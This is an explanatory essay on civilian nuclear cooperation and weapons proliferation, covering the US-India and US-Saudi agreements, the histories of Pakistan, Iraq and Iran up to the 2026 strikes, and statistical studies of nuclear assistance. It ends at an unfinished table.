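In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would resume civilian nuclear trade with India. India would place its civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards but keep its weapons and military facilities outside them. Congress passed the Hyde Act in 2006 to exempt India from the full-scope condition. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the United States had helped found in response to India's test, made its own exception in September 2008, and Congress approved the agreement weeks later.

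Bush's officials wanted India as a partner against a rising China. They argued that thirty years of exclusion had not disarmed India, and that inspectors would at least see more of its reactors. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 existing or planned power reactors under safeguards. Critics replied that a country that had refused to join the NPT was getting the benefits the treaty offered its members. They added that imported fuel for civilian reactors would free India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons. Nobody has shown how much uranium India diverted this way, but the agreement removed a constraint on its weapons program without requiring it to stop making weapon material.

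The predicted exports did not follow. According to the Arms Control Association, by September 2026 no American company had sold India a reactor since the agreement took effect. A 2010 Indian law that could make suppliers liable for accidents deterred them for years. India did gain access to foreign uranium, including from Canada, which resumed deliveries in 2015. The agreement improved relations with New Delhi, which was probably its main purpose, but it has largely failed as a commercial policy.

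### Cooperation with China and its curtailment

The United States signed a nuclear agreement with China in 1985, but Congress blocked exports until the President could certify that China was meeting non-proliferation conditions. American officials worried about Chinese help to other countries' nuclear programmes, and trade under the agreement began only in 1998. In 2007 Westinghouse won a Chinese order for four AP1000 reactors by agreeing to transfer much of the technology, which helped to train a future competitor, as it had earlier done in France. All four reactors started up in 2018 or soon afterwards, and Chinese engineers used the design to develop a larger reactor of their own.

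In October 2018 the Trump administration sharply restricted nuclear exports to China, saying that China was trying to obtain American nuclear technology outside the agreed channels and divert it to military uses. Officials would normally refuse licences for advanced and small reactor technology, and for any new exports to China General Nuclear, a state company that American prosecutors had charged in 2016 with obtaining technical help illegally. They could still approve support for the existing AP1000 reactors case by case.

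American officials were concerned about uses such as submarine propulsion and about Chinese competition in the world market. They no longer feared that reactor exports would give China a first bomb, because it had possessed nuclear weapons since 1964. The restrictions could limit future transfers, but China already had the AP1000 technology.

### The export drive of 2025–2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to seek at least 20 new nuclear cooperation agreements. PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn* quotes the administration's complaint that competitors had exploited American "inaction and indecision". In November 2025 the United States told South Korea that it supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing there, after decades of resisting both.

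American terms had already varied. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed to give up enrichment and reprocessing, a condition that supporters call the "gold standard". Vietnam's 2014 agreement recorded only an intention to buy fuel on the international market. Washington also wanted its partners to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and places without nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops. The IAEA drew up the protocol in 1997 because ordinary safeguards had missed secret work in Iraq and North Korea. Since then, 144 countries have brought it into force.

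The agreement with Saudi Arabia, which the two governments signed in July 2026, requires neither the gold standard nor the Additional Protocol. It would last 30 years. According to the Arms Control Association, it allows enrichment under these conditions:

- The two governments must first complete a two-year joint study and then agree in writing.
- Enrichment may not exceed 5% uranium-235 at first. A second study could lead to a limit of 20%.
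- The United States will not share certain data, including centrifuge designs.
- IAEA inspectors may visit sites involved in the cooperation at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there.

Press reports describe a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run, keeping Saudi staff away from the machines. They add that if the study doesn't support such a plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment without the United States after ten years. Some of the details may be in two confidential letters. If the plant goes ahead, it will be the first time the United States has supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

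Even the lower limit would matter, because enriching natural uranium to 5% takes roughly two thirds of the work needed to reach weapon grade, and reaching 20% takes about nine tenths. Wohlstetter's objection therefore applies to a lawful, inspected enrichment plant as well as to a reprocessing plant. The black box would reduce the danger while American staff controlled the site, but a future Saudi government could seize the plant. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would seek a bomb as soon as possible if Iran developed one.

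The administration expects business for American companies and more influence over the Saudi programme. Its supporters add that Russia or China would otherwise supply the kingdom with fewer conditions. That fear is reasonable for reactors, since Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies have all received invitations to bid for the first two. The argument is weaker for enrichment. The Arms Control Association points out that neither Russia nor China has given Saudi Arabia enrichment technology, that Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines discourage such sales, and that Russia prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's lifetime. The association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) warns that other buyers will ask for the same terms.

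American politicians have also changed their positions. As a senator, Marco Rubio wrote a bill that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment. As Secretary of State, he sent the President a memorandum supporting the agreement. Jim Risch, who chairs the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called for the gold standard in November 2025 but now defends the agreement as safe.

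In October 2026, Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced a resolution to block the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement, which they call "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*). WGAU's *Senate vote will test support for Trump's nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that the Senate would vote on 8 December on whether to take up the resolution. Even if both houses passed it, Trump would almost certainly veto it. The agreement is due to take effect on 14 December, but the two governments must first exchange diplomatic notes, and Trump insists that Saudi Arabia must also establish relations with Israel, a condition not in the text. The Democratic majorities that take over Congress in January could still obstruct the agreement's implementation, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear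 Deal* (2026).

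## Pakistan, Iraq and Iran from the 1970s to 2026

Pakistan, Iraq and Iran each started up an imported research reactor between 1965 and 1967 and later set out to enrich uranium in secret. The reactors' suppliers did not provide the enrichment technology. Much of it derived from centrifuges that Urenco, the British, West German and Dutch company, used to make fuel for power stations. Individuals stole or sold the designs without any government's permission. The reactors and the training that came with them also contributed, in different ways in each country.

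| Country | Reactor | Supplier | Start-up | Heat output | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | PARR-1, near Islamabad | United States | 1965 | 5 megawatts, later 10 | About 90% enriched, under 20% since 1991 |
| Pakistan | KANUPP, Karachi | Canada | 1971 | About 430 megawatts | Natural uranium, with heavy water |
| Iraq | IRT, Tuwaitha | Soviet Union | 1967 | 2 megawatts, later 5 | 10% enriched, later up to 80% |
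| Iraq | Osirak, Tuwaitha | France | Never | 40 megawatts | 93% enriched |
| Iran | Tehran Research Reactor | United States | 1967 | 5 megawatts | 93% enriched, under 20% since 1993 |

### Pakistan's reactors and engineers

In the 1950s Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission wanted to buy an NRX, the Canadian reactor type that India copied as CIRUS, for about $7 million. Mansoor Ahmed recounts in *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb* (2022) that government planners gave priority to a hydroelectric dam. Pakistan settled for a 5-megawatt pool reactor from AMF, the American company that had supplied Israel, and an American grant paid part of the cost. The reactor started up in December 1965 and has been under IAEA inspection ever since.

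A pool reactor of this size makes around 10 grams of plutonium a year on its original fuel. In the early 1990s Pakistani engineers doubled the reactor's power and switched it to fuel enriched to less than 20%. It then made about 100 grams a year, a rate at which 8 kg would take 80 years. American officials worried more about the old fuel than about the plutonium. They tried to get the fuel back in 2009, but Pakistan put them off, partly because it feared that the press would accuse the United States of taking its nuclear weapons.

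Training contributed more to Pakistan's weapons programme than the reactor did. In the 1960s Pakistan sent hundreds of scientists and engineers to the United States, Britain and Canada. In 1972 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto put Munir Ahmad Khan in charge of the Atomic Energy Commission. Khan had trained at Argonne and worked for the IAEA in Vienna for more than a decade. Under him the commission mined and processed uranium for the weapons programme and designed a nuclear device. But several of the leading designers had ordinary doctorates in theoretical physics from British universities, and no restriction on nuclear training would have prevented them from earning those degrees.

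Canada supplied a much larger reactor, the KANUPP power station near Karachi, under a 1965 contract and with Canadian loans. It generated 137 megawatts of electricity. If it made plutonium at the same rate as Argentina's Atucha station, it could have produced roughly 40 kg a year at full power, or five of the IAEA's significant quantities. It seldom ran at full power for long. IAEA inspectors visited it from the start. After India's test, Canada demanded wider safeguards. Pakistan refused, and Canada stopped supplying fuel, heavy water and spare parts at the end of 1976.

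After Canada withdrew, Pakistan taught itself to make KANUPP's fuel, so inspectors could no longer check the number of fuel bundles against Canadian shipping records. In 1981 the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that fuel had gone missing. Pakistan accepted more cameras and other equipment over the next two years, and nobody has shown that it diverted anything.

KANUPP probably helped the weapons programme mainly through what its staff learned. In 1998 Pakistan started its own 50-megawatt (approximate) heavy-water reactor at Khushab, which no inspector visits. Its builders had colleagues who had run KANUPP, also a heavy-water reactor, for 25 years and made its fuel. Khushab supplied plutonium for later weapons, but Pakistan already had uranium bombs by then.

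### The French contract and the stolen centrifuges

Bhutto's commission first planned to use plutonium. In 1974 it hired Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles, which would soon sell a similar plant to South Korea, to design a reprocessing plant at Chashma. The French and Pakistani governments signed the final agreement in March 1976. The plant would handle 100 tonnes of used fuel a year. KANUPP could discharge only about 20 tonnes a year at full power, so Pakistan had no civilian need for a plant that size unless it built many more nuclear power stations, as it said it would.

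The safeguards were strict on paper. IAEA inspectors would have access to the plant and to any other plant Pakistan built using the same method within 20 years. American officials objected anyway, for the reasons Albert Wohlstetter was then setting out. In August 1976 Kissinger offered to sell Pakistan 110 attack aircraft if it gave up the plant. Bhutto refused, and the United States suspended economic aid in 1977.

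France had announced in December 1976 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, but it did not want to break a signed contract, so it proposed changing the design to produce plutonium mixed with uranium, which is harder to use in a weapon. General Zia ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto, rejected the change, and in the summer of 1978 France abandoned the contract. The company had by then delivered most of the drawings but little of the equipment. Pakistan used what it had learned from European companies to build a small reprocessing plant near Islamabad, outside safeguards. The plant had little fuel to process until the Khushab reactor was running.

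While the United States focused on Chashma, Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist with degrees from Delft and Leuven, had worked since 1972 for a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco. He translated and copied centrifuge documents, noted which companies made the parts, and went home at the end of 1975. Pakistan then bought components from European suppliers, many of which faced no export controls on individual parts. A West German company sold it a plant to make uranium hexafluoride. The United States restored aid to Pakistan after France withdrew, but cut it off again in April 1979, when it understood what Khan was building at Kahuta. It resumed aid in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

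Kahuta was producing weapon-grade uranium by the mid-1980s. Khan later said that in 1982 China had also given Pakistan a bomb design and 50 kg of highly enriched uranium, which would be two significant quantities. Pakistan tested its weapons in May 1998, two weeks after India's second round of tests.

Pakistan's first bombs owed a great deal to civilian industry, but little to American civilian help beyond the education of some of the people involved. Urenco's centrifuges were civilian machines, and Khan could study them because the Netherlands treated his employer as an ordinary engineering firm. Agreements for cooperation and IAEA inspections did not cover theft from a supplier's own territory.

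### Iraq's reactors and laboratories

Iraq's first nuclear help came from the West. In 1957 the Baghdad Pact, an anti-Soviet alliance that included Britain, Turkey, Iran and Pakistan, opened a nuclear training centre in Baghdad. After the 1958 revolution, the centre moved to Tehran and Iraq turned to the Soviet Union, which built Iraq a small reactor at Tuwaitha, as it did for other client states. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969.

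In 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, asked France for a power reactor of a type good at making plutonium. France had stopped building that type and instead sold Iraq Osirak, a research reactor modelled on one near Paris and designed to test materials under intense radiation. France was buying large amounts of Iraqi oil and also wanted to sell Iraq weapons. It agreed to supply the same 93% enriched fuel that the reactor near Paris used. French engineers later developed a fuel enriched to less than 10%, and France offered it as a substitute, but Iraq insisted on the fuel specified in the contract. France sent the fuel in small consignments to limit the risk, and only about 12 kg of uranium had arrived by 1981.

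Italy sold Iraq laboratories for making reactor fuel and for separating radioactive materials, including small amounts of plutonium. Together with a reactor, these laboratories would let Iraqi chemists practise the plutonium route to a bomb, though on a scale far too small to produce one.

The danger posed by Osirak is still disputed. In normal use, the reactor would have made very little plutonium because its fuel was so highly enriched. Iraq could have made more by putting natural uranium around the core. IAEA studies ruled out production of 8 kg of plutonium a year in reactors below 25 megawatts, but Osirak's power was 40 megawatts. Estimates of how much plutonium it could have made through this kind of misuse range from about 1 kg to 10 kg a year. Roger Richter, an American inspector who resigned from the IAEA in June 1981, told the US Senate that Iraq could hide the extra uranium between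 inspectors' visits. His former superiors replied that the inspectors would have noticed. French technicians were also due to work at the reactor for years, and they would have been hard to deceive.

### The dispute over the 1981 strike

Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had started up, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The Israeli government argued that it had stopped Iraq from getting a bomb, and many people accepted this after American troops fought Iraq in 1991 without facing a nuclear weapon.

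The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disputes this in "Revisiting Osirak" (*International Security*, 2011) and her book *Unclear Physics* (2016), drawing on Iraqi documents and interviews with Iraqi scientists. In her account, Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the strike. Some scientists had looked at the options, but Saddam had given no clear order, and the physicist best able to lead the work, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was under arrest. After the strike, Saddam released Jafar and asked him to develop enrichment in secret. Staff and budgets grew many times over during the 1980s. Braut-Hegghammer does credit the strike with one benefit to Israel, which was to push Iraq towards a slower and more difficult technical route.

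Saddam may have wanted a bomb well before 1981. Hal Brands and David Palkki, writing in the same journal in 2011, quote captured recordings and records in which he describes how a nuclear weapon would let Arab armies fight a long conventional war against Israel. Defenders of the strike can argue from this that Iraq would have started a weapons programme even without it, and would have done so with a working reactor and a larger stock of French fuel.

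Both accounts can be true, since a leader may want a bomb for years without funding a serious attempt. The timing of Jafar's release and the growth of the programme fit Braut-Hegghammer's explanation well. It is harder to say what Iraq would have done with Osirak. To make enough plutonium for a bomb, it would have had to deceive French staff and IAEA inspectors for a year or more, then process the uranium in a plant much larger than the Italian laboratories. Such a plan would probably have failed or been discovered. The enrichment programme that replaced Osirak stayed hidden for ten years, although inspectors visited Iraq twice a year.

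Iraq's main enrichment method used large magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The Manhattan Project had used this method and then dropped it as too expensive. The American government had published most of the details, so Iraqi engineers could work from open literature and buy ordinary industrial equipment. German engineers who had worked on Urenco centrifuges sold Iraq drawings and advice for a second method. By early 1991 Iraq had spent billions of dollars and produced only about a kilogram of slightly enriched uranium.

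Imported civilian facilities gave Iraqi scientists practice in producing plutonium. In the late 1980s the scientists made fuel from natural uranium in the Italian fuel laboratory, secretly irradiated it in the Soviet reactor, and separated a few grams of plutonium in the Italian chemical laboratory. IAEA inspectors did not detect this at the time.

### The plan to seize the reactor fuel

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and expected a war with the United States. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons industries, ordered a crash programme to build one bomb by about April 1991. The enrichment plants would not be ready for years, so the scientists planned to use the highly enriched fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for research reactors.

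Fresh and lightly used fuel at Tuwaitha, including the French fuel that the 1981 strike had not touched, contained about 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. The uranium-235 in it amounted to a little under one significant quantity. Inspectors came every six months and found all the fuel in place in November 1990, so Iraq could expect no further count until the spring. Iraqi engineers built equipment to dissolve the fuel and recover the uranium, but they had not begun to process it when American aircraft bombed Tuwaitha in January 1991.

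The April deadline was almost certainly unrealistic. Iraq had no tested weapon design, and some of the Soviet fuel needed further enrichment, for which Iraq did not yet have a working centrifuge cascade. With another year, Iraq might have built a single crude device that no missile could carry.

The IAEA learned of Iraq's plan to use its reactor fuel for a bomb only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan and Iraq decided to disclose the plan before he could. By then the agency had accounted for the fuel and sent it out of the country. Inspection had worked as designed, because Iraq would have had to break the seals and inspectors would have discovered this at their next visit. But Iraq thought it could carry out the plan before then. The few dozen kilograms of reactor fuel came closer to giving Iraq a bomb than anything else foreign suppliers sold it for civilian use. Suppliers could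 have avoided the risk by selling only fuel enriched to less than 20%.

### Iran under the Shah

Iran signed its agreement for cooperation with the United States in March 1957. Its 5-megawatt pool reactor, another AMF model, started up at the University of Tehran in 1967. That September the United States delivered 5.5 kg of uranium enriched to 93%, about a fifth of a significant quantity, and 112 grams of plutonium for neutron sources. Iran signed the NPT on the day it opened for signature in 1968.

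Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah, announced a far bigger programme in 1974, after the rise in oil prices. He wanted 23,000 megawatts of nuclear electricity within about twenty years and argued that oil was too valuable to burn. Siemens's subsidiary Kraftwerk Union began building two large reactors at Bushehr on the Persian Gulf, and Framatome won an order for two more. Iran lent $1 billion to the French atomic energy commission towards the Eurodif enrichment plant in return for the right to a tenth of its output.

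Iran had very few nuclear engineers. In 1975 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to train about 50 in a special master's course that the Iranian government paid for. Students and some professors protested that MIT was selling places to a dictator who might want a bomb. MIT replied that the course taught reactor engineering, which it already taught to foreigners.

American companies hoped to sell Iran up to eight reactors, but the two governments negotiated for four years over reprocessing. The Ford administration was willing to consider a reprocessing plant in Iran if several countries owned it, while the Carter administration wanted a veto over any reprocessing of American fuel. The Shah denied any military intention, but Akbar Etemad, the first head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said much later that the Shah had wanted to be able to build a weapon if a neighbour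 did. If Etemad was right, the American worry about reprocessing was justified, even though Iran was a close ally.

The 1979 revolution stopped almost all of Iran's nuclear work. The new government cancelled or suspended the contracts, Kraftwerk Union withdrew from Bushehr with one reactor mostly built, and many of the engineers emigrated. The United States stopped supplying fuel for the Tehran reactor.

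Iran continued to benefit from some of the American help after the change of government. Ali Akbar Salehi, who had earned a doctorate in nuclear engineering at MIT in 1977, later ran the atomic energy organisation for about a decade. In a secret experiment around 1990, Iranian scientists irradiated uranium in the reactor and separated a very small amount of plutonium, which they did not declare. As in Iraq, the quantities were useful only for learning. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists the Tehran laboratory where the plutonium was separated among the sites inspectors can no longer check.

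Iran's enrichment programme had other origins. From 1987 Iran bought centrifuge drawings and parts from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, so its first machines were based on the designs he had taken from the Netherlands. China agreed to build a plant at Isfahan to convert uranium into hexafluoride, but withdrew in 1997 under American pressure. Iran kept the designs and built the plant itself, much as Pakistan had kept the French drawings. Russia took over the unfinished station at Bushehr in 1995 on the old Soviet terms, supplying the fuel and taking it back once spent. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. Iran says its programme has always been peaceful, while the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003.

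### How the Tehran reactor became a reason to enrich

After the United States stopped fuel deliveries, Argentina agreed to convert the Tehran reactor to fuel enriched to just under 20%, and in 1993 it supplied about 116 kg of uranium. The United States was promoting the same conversion elsewhere. By 2009 the fuel was running out, and Iran asked the IAEA to help it buy more, explaining that the reactor made medical isotopes for hundreds of thousands of patients.

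American officials saw an opportunity to reduce Iran's stock of enriched uranium, and in October 2009 the IAEA proposed a swap. Iran would send abroad 1,200 kg of its low-enriched uranium, then about three quarters of its stock. Russia would enrich it further, and France would make it into fuel plates for a reactor that produced medical isotopes. For about a year, Iran would have too little enriched uranium left to make a bomb quickly.

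Iranian negotiators accepted the idea at first, but politicians from several factions attacked it at home. They pointed out that Iran would give up its uranium months before it received any fuel, and that foreign suppliers had broken earlier contracts. France, for example, had never delivered uranium from Eurodif. Iran asked for a simultaneous exchange on its own soil, and the other governments refused because this would have left the uranium in Iran while they made the fuel.

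On 9 February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to almost 20% at Natanz, saying it needed fuel for the Tehran reactor. In May it agreed with Brazil and Turkey to send 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium to Turkey after all. But Iran had made much more by then, so the same amount was only about half its stock, and it did not promise to stop enriching to 20%. The United States rejected the deal, and the Security Council imposed new sanctions in June.

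Iran did need fuel for the reactor, but it soon enriched far more uranium than the reactor required. It could not make its own fuel plates until 2012, so for two years the new uranium could not be used to produce medical isotopes. The Argentine fuel had lasted about 18 years, or some 6.5 kg of uranium a year. By early 2014 Iran had enriched about 300 kg to almost 20%, enough for more than forty years at that rate. Enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach weapon grade, so this stock shortened the time Iran would need to make a bomb. The reactor the United States gave Iran in 1967 provided little plutonium and a small amount of weapon-grade uranium. Four decades later, the need to fuel it gave Iran an argument for enrichment that many developing countries found reasonable.

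Without the Tehran reactor, Iran would have found it much harder to give a civilian reason for enriching uranium to 20%, because none of its power reactors uses fuel enriched to that level. It could have argued for enrichment in general on other grounds, and it had been enriching to lower levels since 2006 for power stations it had not yet built.

The 2015 nuclear agreement let Iran import fuel for the Tehran reactor but limited its enrichment to 3.67% and its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Iran resumed enrichment to 20% in January 2021 and began enriching to 60% that April, after sabotage at Natanz. Iran again cited medical isotopes, but the Tehran reactor's fuel did not require 60% uranium, and officials were fairly open about wanting to put pressure on Washington.

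### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

The IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States attacked three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later.

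The IAEA estimates that Iran held these amounts of enriched uranium in the form of hexafluoride when the attacks began:

| Enrichment | Uranium |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |

The 20% uranium alone would have fuelled the Tehran reactor for about 28 years. The 60% uranium contained roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said it could be enough for up to ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one.

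The attacks damaged the unfinished heavy-water reactor near Arak and seven facilities that had held nuclear material, including the main enrichment plants. They spared the American-supplied reactor in Tehran but hit the plant at Isfahan that made its fuel plates, so Iran may again have trouble fueling it.

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites that autumn, Grossi told the board (IAEA, 2025). Iran Daily's *Iran confirms IAEA inspections of nuclear sites last week* lists the Tehran reactor among them. Iran still kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. In November 2025, after the board demanded more information, Iran cancelled the agreement that had let inspectors return.

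The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Later attacks damaged a heavy-water plant, the entrances at Natanz and a building about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr. Since then inspectors have visited only Bushehr, in June and September. Its reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5% and matters least for weapons.

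A ceasefire began in April. According to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), a June memorandum between the United States and Iran required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions. Fighting resumed on 8 July, and no inspector has confirmed any dilution.

In its newest report, of 13 November, the agency says it has not found the Isfahan plant that Iran declared in 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex that was among the targets of the 2025 strikes. Iran stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in tunnels at Isfahan before the strikes, and satellite pictures from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance. The agency cannot tell whether the uranium is still there.

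Iran told the IAEA that talks on inspection cannot proceed during "persistent, explicit, and public threats" from the American president, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential. The fear that inspection reports help to choose targets is understandable in a country under attack, but Iran was restricting inspectors long before June 2025, and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

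People who fear that bombing will push Iran to build a weapon often cite Braut-Hegghammer's account of Osirak. Both countries became harder to inspect after they were bombed, but the comparison is otherwise loose. Iraq in 1981 had neither enriched uranium of its own nor a programme to make it, while Iran in 2025 had nearly 20 years' experience of enrichment and a stock close to weapon grade. Bombing could therefore destroy much more in Iran, but it also left more behind. There is no public evidence that Iran has responded as Iraq did. Grossi said in October 2026 that Iran had not tried to rebuild the sites damaged by American strikes (reported by the Lithuanian news agency ELTA in *TATENA vadovas*, 2026), though he could say less about places his inspectors have never seen.

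Diplomacy has stalled. Iranian officials reject proposals to send the enriched uranium abroad, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026). The same issue was the sticking point in 2009. Ya Libnan's *Iran vows to break stalemate* (2026) reported on 3 December that Trump no longer thought an agreement necessary and that Iran was threatening to break the American blockade of its ports. IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to verify this kind of uranium every month, but they had not seen Iran's for almost eighteen months.

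## What statistical studies say about civilian help and weapons

Historians have written a great deal about nuclear help to Pakistan, Iraq and Iran because people suspected those governments of wanting the bomb. Denmark received an American reactor grant and highly enriched fuel but attracts far less attention, because it never tried to build a weapon. Any general judgement about civilian help has to include countries like Denmark, so since 2009 several political scientists have tried to compare most of the world's countries over about half a century.

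Statistical studies typically use a dataset of roughly 6,000 "country-years", each of which is one country in one year. Researchers check whether countries that have had nuclear help start weapons programmes, or build a first bomb, more often than countries that have not. Their results differ, largely because they count different things as help.

### Agreements, training and research reactors

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used the broadest measure, a set of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of governments signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the likelihood. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist, and developed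 the argument in a book, *Atomic Assistance* (2012).

A government that already has trained engineers and a reactor can expect to build a bomb faster and for less money than one starting from nothing. If a neighbour then threatens it, the lower cost may make a bomb seem worth building. On this view, civilian help matters most when a country also faces a threat, as India did after China's nuclear test in 1964.

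Miller objects that the agreements in Fuhrmann's data are promises, some of which led to very little. More than twenty countries, including Luxembourg and New Zealand, signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller also thinks it close to tautological to test whether general nuclear know-how is associated with nuclear weapons, because nobody can build a bomb without it. This second objection is strong for studies of which countries built a bomb but weaker for studies of which decided to seek one, since a government can make that decision before it has any nuclear industry, as China's did in 1955.

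### Which came first

A harder problem is reverse causation. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to sign civilian nuclear agreements, because they bring training and equipment. If researchers date its weapons programme from a later, more visible step, the help will appear to come before the programme even though the government already wanted a bomb when it signed.

Researchers often measure help a year before the outcome, but a year is too short if the decision to seek weapons stayed secret for longer. Start dates are also uncertain. Researchers could reasonably date the start of India's programme to 1964, when work on underground explosions probably began, or to 1972, when Indira Gandhi approved the final preparations for a test.

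Fuhrmann tried to correct for this by estimating two equations together, one for how many agreements a country had and one for whether it sought weapons, so that each could influence the other. Civilian help still raised the likelihood of a weapons programme. But this kind of correction needs a factor that affects how much help a country gets and does not otherwise affect its wish for a bomb, and such factors are hard to find. In another study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that suppliers favour their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democratic suppliers also favour other democracies. An ally may feel safe enough to do without a bomb, while a country with a dangerous enemy has more reason to want one. Suppliers' choices could therefore make civilian help look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

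In *Correspondence* (2010), Bluth, Kroenig and two colleagues criticized Fuhrmann's article in the journal that had published it, and Fuhrmann replied. Matthew Kroenig's earlier research had distinguished dangerous from ordinary assistance, a distinction that Fuhrmann's findings call into question.

### Sensitive assistance

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, counted only sensitive nuclear assistance, which he defined as help designing or building weapons, the supply of significant quantities of weapon-grade material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants that could make such material. He left out scientific exchanges, uranium mining, fuel services, and research and power reactors. His definition therefore excludes almost everything the United States gave under Atoms for Peace.

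He found twelve recipients of sensitive assistance between 1945 and 2000: China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea. The six suppliers were the Soviet Union, France, China, Italy, West Germany and Pakistan. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in those years, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance.

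Kroenig then estimated how much this help multiplied a country's yearly risk of acquiring the bomb, after allowing for its wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, political system and trade. He did so in three ways:

| Countries compared | Increase in risk | Risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 711% | About 8 |
| Only countries with a weapons programme | 338% | About 4 |
| Recipients matched with similar non-recipients | Over 1,200% | More than 13 |

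The comparison among countries with weapons programmes is the most useful because it partly answers the objection about reverse causation. All these countries had shown that they wanted a bomb, and those that received sensitive assistance were still more likely to get one. Their leaders may not have been equally determined, though, and statistical matching cannot pair countries by determination, only by measured features such as income and rivalry.

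The percentages are less precise than they look because they are based on very few events. In the comparison of all countries, Kroenig's model has nine explanatory variables for nine acquisitions. His standard errors imply 95% ranges of about 2 to 28 for the figure of 8 and just over 1 to about 17 for the figure of 4. He removed China, Israel and Pakistan in turn and got similar results each time, so the finding doesn't depend on any one of them.

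Deciding what counts as assistance also takes judgement. Kroenig counts Iraq as a recipient because of the Italian laboratories, which could separate only small amounts of plutonium, and Brazil because of German enrichment technology that never worked commercially. He leaves out India, although an American company sold it designs for the Trombay reprocessing plant. Adding India would strengthen the result, since four of the nine new nuclear powers would then have had such help. Kroenig describes Egypt as a country that failed to get a bomb after the Soviet Union and China refused to help, but he also lists it as a recipient of French reprocessing help from 1980.

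Even so, the main finding is believable, because a reprocessing or enrichment plant supplies the fissile material that bomb programmes usually lack.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's technical cooperation, which falls between the kinds of help Kroenig and Fuhrmann studied. It pays for projects in fields such as medicine and farming as well as nuclear energy. Brown and Kaplow found that countries receiving projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel, were more likely to seek weapons. Reverse causation is a problem here too, because members propose the projects, and a government that already wants a bomb can ask for help with uranium.

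### Power reactors and fifteen weapons programmes

Miller asked more narrowly whether countries with nuclear power programmes are more likely to seek weapons. He left out research reactors because many countries that have them, such as Ghana and Jamaica, never built a power station. For the years 1954 to 2000, he compared the yearly rates at which countries with and without an operating power reactor began weapons programmes. He then repeated the comparison, also counting reactors under construction.

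He gives rates. Multiplying each rate by the number of country-years gives the approximate number of weapons programmes in that group. The last column below shows how many programmes each group would have had if reactors made no difference.

| Group | Country-years | Yearly rate | Programmes begun | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
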